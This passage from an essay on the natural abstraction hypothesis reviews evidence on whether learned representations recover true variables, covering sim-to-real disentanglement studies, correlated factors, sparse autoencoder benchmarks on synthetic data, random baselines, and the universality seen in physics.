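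Finally, experimenters can write down before training which variable they expect the learner to recover, which relabellings they will permit, what score counts as recovery, and which conditions would make a failure count against the hypothesis. Otherwise, they could search for a match afterwards. With 20 independent candidate variables, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Fixing the conditions would also settle in advance whether a learner is general and capable enough for Wentworth's proviso to apply. Advance predictions don't correct a biased choice of world, and they can't cover real surprises like the structure factor. Experimenters can only test such a variable by predicting that it will also appear in a new world.

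These designs barely affect premise 4. People built every learner in these experiments, and a random choice among existing designs would still be a choice among human inventions. This is a serious gap if the claim is that any mind would find the same abstractions. But learners built by people are the right ones to test for the narrower question of whether the AI systems that people build will share concepts with them. The reader who first raised the objection with Wentworth acknowledged that advanced AI in the real world would most likely be subject to the same human influences.

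## Why success in a simulated world may not carry over to realistic data

The AI systems people build learn from text, photographs and video, so even the narrower question needs evidence that results from simulated worlds hold for such data. The results may not carry over, because in realistic data high-level variables are correlated and act at many scales at once, many are rare, and nobody knows how many there are. Some, such as money and justice, also depend on what people believe.

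Success in simulation is even less likely to carry over because experimenters tend to simulate worlds that are already well understood, and those worlds usually have good high-level variables. Suppose learners recover the known variables in 90% of worlds with good high-level variables and in none of the others. Experimenters who test only the first kind will report 90% success, whether that kind makes up 80% of all worlds or 20%. Across all worlds, the success rate would be 72% in the first case and 18% in the second.

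The choice can matter a great deal, as it did for the artificial grammars in which every group of symbols was equally common in every class.

### From renderings to photographs

Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of transfer in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They built a closed box in which a robot arm holds up a 3D-printed object, and photographed all 1,036,800 combinations of seven factors: six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. They also rendered every scene twice, once in a simple style and once so realistically that the images look practically the same as the photographs.

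They trained 270 variational autoencoders on the three collections, using six methods, and measured how well each one disentangled the factors. Autoencoders trained on either kind of rendering did poorly on the photographs. The choice of method and settings carried over better. Those that did best on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and those that did best on the simple renderings did so 78% of the time. If nothing had carried over, the figure would have been 50%.

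*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) repeated the test with a newer method, DEAR, and one of the older ones. The score is the accuracy with which one can tell from the learned variables which factor the experimenter manipulated:

| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
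| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Both methods did as well on photographs as on renderings when they trained on the same collection they were tested on. They failed only when the test images came from the other collection, whether they had trained on photographs or renderings. This failure is less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis than it looks, because the hypothesis concerns what learners find in their own training data. But the photographs show a world almost as artificial as the one in the renderings, since all seven factors vary independently and the experimenters knew what they were.

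Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a less tidy scene, in which a robot finger with three joints moves a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The finger can hide the cube from view. It can't pass through the cube, so the factors are correlated. They rendered a million images, about 0.07% of the 1.5 billion possible scenes, and took 1,809 labelled photographs of a real robot.

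Of the 1,080 autoencoders, only those with weak supervision fully disentangled the factors. These were trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels for which factor it was. The cube's rotation and the finger's lowest joint were the hardest factors to learn, probably because they change only a few pixels. When data has detail at many scales, a small detail may matter as much as a large one, but reconstruction error gives it little weight.

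Dittadi and colleagues then trained small predictors to read the factors from the learned variables. Some were trained only on red cubes and tested on other colours that had appeared in the autoencoder's training data. In these tests, more disentangled variables went with more accurate predictions. On real photographs, the relationship was "minor at best". Adding noise to the training images helped much more, and brought the average error in the cube's position on the photographs below 5% along each axis. However, the researchers had designed part of this noise by eye to imitate the lighting in the photographs, so the improvement depended partly on knowing how the simulation differed from real data.

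Later work has mostly relied on some real data. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023), a robot learned in simulation to push a puck. The researchers then trained a representation on 500 real images and fitted a linear map between the simulated and real representations of the same poses. The robot reached the goal in 23 of 30 real trials. This is mild evidence that the two representations converged, roughly up to a linear map, although people had to supply the matching poses. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) also found, in *Transferring disentangled representations*, that some disentanglement remains when moving from synthetic to real images, but they list correlated factors and scarce labels among the main obstacles.

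### When the factors are correlated

Tall people tend to have long feet. Suppose that height h and foot length f both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that a learner has to describe people with two independent variables. It cannot use h and f. It can use

size = h + f and proportion = h − f,

which are uncorrelated, and independent if h and f follow bell curves. These are the same sums and differences that the mixture learner made from magnetization and energy.

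Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). If the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent latent variables, the model can match the data perfectly only if its variables mix the factors. Variables that keep the factors separate therefore fit worse, whereas in the earlier theorem by Locatello and colleagues, which covers independent factors, they fit as well as many alternatives.

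They trained 4,260 models on images in which they had made chosen pairs of factors correlated. In one collection, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. A score for how hard it is to separate two factors rose with the strength of the correlation:

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Typical uncorrelated pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
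| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

In the inspected models, one learned variable typically followed the shared trend and another followed the departures from it, just as size and proportion do. The effect was much smaller in the other two datasets for which this comparison was reported. On Gondal and colleagues' robot arm, a strong correlation between the joints raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.20.

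A learner that recovers a person's overall size instead of their height and foot length has not necessarily made a mistake. Height and foot length each give a rough estimate of size, so size is closer to a natural latent over the two than either measurement is. But the learner would fail a test whose answer key lists only height and foot length.

The mixing is also fairly easy to undo for someone who knows the factors. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues reduced the score for the strongest correlation from 0.38 to 0.17. Weak supervision often gave perfect disentanglement at any correlation strength, but it requires pairs of examples in which only one factor changes. Neighbouring video frames come close to this, but ordinary text has no obvious equivalent.

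### Sparse autoencoders on features with a known answer

Research on language models now faces the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activations into separate features. A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the d's are learned directions and only a few of the coefficients z are nonzero for any one input. There are usually many more directions than activations, on the theory that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test the method on artificial activations made from known ones.

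In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct number active. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, and one of them found only three of the 3,200.

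In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common. At these frequencies, the rarest half of the features account for less than 1% of all feature activity, so missing them barely raises the error that an autoencoder is trained to minimize.

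In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations between features and a hierarchy in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They packed 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and gave the autoencoders room for only 4,096, because they expect real networks to have more features than any autoencoder can hold. This shortage makes an autoencoder more likely to mix several features in one direction. The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88 (where 1 is perfect) at detecting when features were active, while probes trained with labels scored 0.97.

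The artificial data reproduced several patterns that researchers had already seen in real language models. For example, the Matryoshka design finds good features but reconstructs poorly, while the Matching Pursuit design reconstructs well but finds poor features. These matches are encouraging, but matching known results is easier than predicting new ones. The ranking of designs also depends on the artificial world, since Matryoshka was among the three designs that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler world.

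Failure seems to carry over more reliably than success. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, their features are straight directions by construction, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work in a real network. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to check the indirect scores researchers use to judge autoencoders on real models. One score, TPP, checks whether deleting the features tied to one class harms only that class. At its standard setting, its rank correlation with true recovery was −0.03. TPP was unreliable on real models too. At larger settings, it fell as training went on, and *SAEBench* (2025) had found higher TPP scores for a language model with random weights than for the trained one.

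The accuracy of small probes tracked true recovery much better on the artificial data. Chanin does not claim that this makes it a correct measure for language models, where the true variables are not known and so cannot be used to check it.

### Random baselines and repeated runs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the usual scores on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. Their baseline was an autoencoder in which each feature's direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting direction. It scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on how easily another language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), on small probes (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

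This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction 37° from its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. When the directions could not move, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score also dropped clearly in another. So these scores are not proof that an autoencoder has found the true features, but training does improve on chance.

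An earlier study of chess found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. On language, however, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the scores for how well features could be described were often similar for the two, especially in larger models. They suggest that words already provide rare, meaningful features, which even a random network passes on, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The scores did not reflect that the trained networks' features became less tied to single words in later layers. *SAEBench* did find clear advantages for a trained model on most tests that use labelled concepts.

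Agreement between runs can be tested without knowing the true variables, and it is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, 2% of features closely matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was close to its final quality much earlier. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that change between runs still span nearly the same subspaces. The runs therefore seem to differ mainly in their coordinates, as with the dimer model's two slopes.

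### Concepts that depend on their users

The balls in a box collide the same way whatever anyone believes about energy, but a banknote is money only while people accept it. If everybody stopped accepting it, the paper would not change, so a description of the note alone is not enough to determine whether it is money. Wentworth thinks it very likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less certain about human values themselves, which can differ widely between cultures.

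Money depends on people's beliefs about what others will accept, and the simulated worlds in these experiments contain no agents with such beliefs. One could build a world that does by letting simulated traders learn which goods to accept in exchange. Some runs might settle on shells and others on silver, much as a cold magnet settles on up or down, but the variable "whatever others will accept" would be useful in every run. Justice would be harder to study this way, because people disagree about what it requires even when they agree on the facts.

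### When the details do not matter

Results from a simple model can still carry over to real systems, as an example from physics shows. Near a fluid's critical point, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour shrinks roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33. The magnetization of the three-dimensional Ising model has the same exponent, even though real molecules have no up or down spins and do not sit on a grid.

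Renormalization theory explains why. If one zooms out from a critical system in d dimensions by a factor b, a small extra influence of strength g becomes

g′ = b^(d − Δ) g,

where Δ is the scaling dimension of the quantity that it acts on. In the two-dimensional Ising model, an influence with Δ = 4 shrinks to a millionth of its strength when b is 1,000. A magnetic field, with Δ = 1/8, grows about 420,000-fold. A modeller can safely leave out the first influence but not the field, even if the field is far too weak to notice in a small patch.

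The reply therefore works only if every difference between the model and reality becomes negligible at the scale of interest, and only for quantities that don't depend on the neglected details. For example, the Ising model does not predict water's critical temperature, which does depend on them. Physicists know which differences become negligible in many critical systems, but not in glasses, which is why softness remains uncertified. There is no comparable theory for minds or societies. For language, the closest result is the prediction of learning curves from two measured decay rates, a prediction that does not depend on whether sentences have a tree structure.

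Without such a theory, experimenters can vary the simulation and see which results hold. Gondal and colleagues' simple renderings were at least as useful as the realistic ones for choosing a method, so realism apparently mattered little for that purpose. Matryoshka still led in feature quality after changes to the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy in *SynthSAEBench*. By contrast, when Chanin varied the same artificial data, the correlation between true recovery and another common score, SCR, ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These checks cover only the variations somebody thinks to try, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list "unknown unknowns" as the most important limitation of their data.
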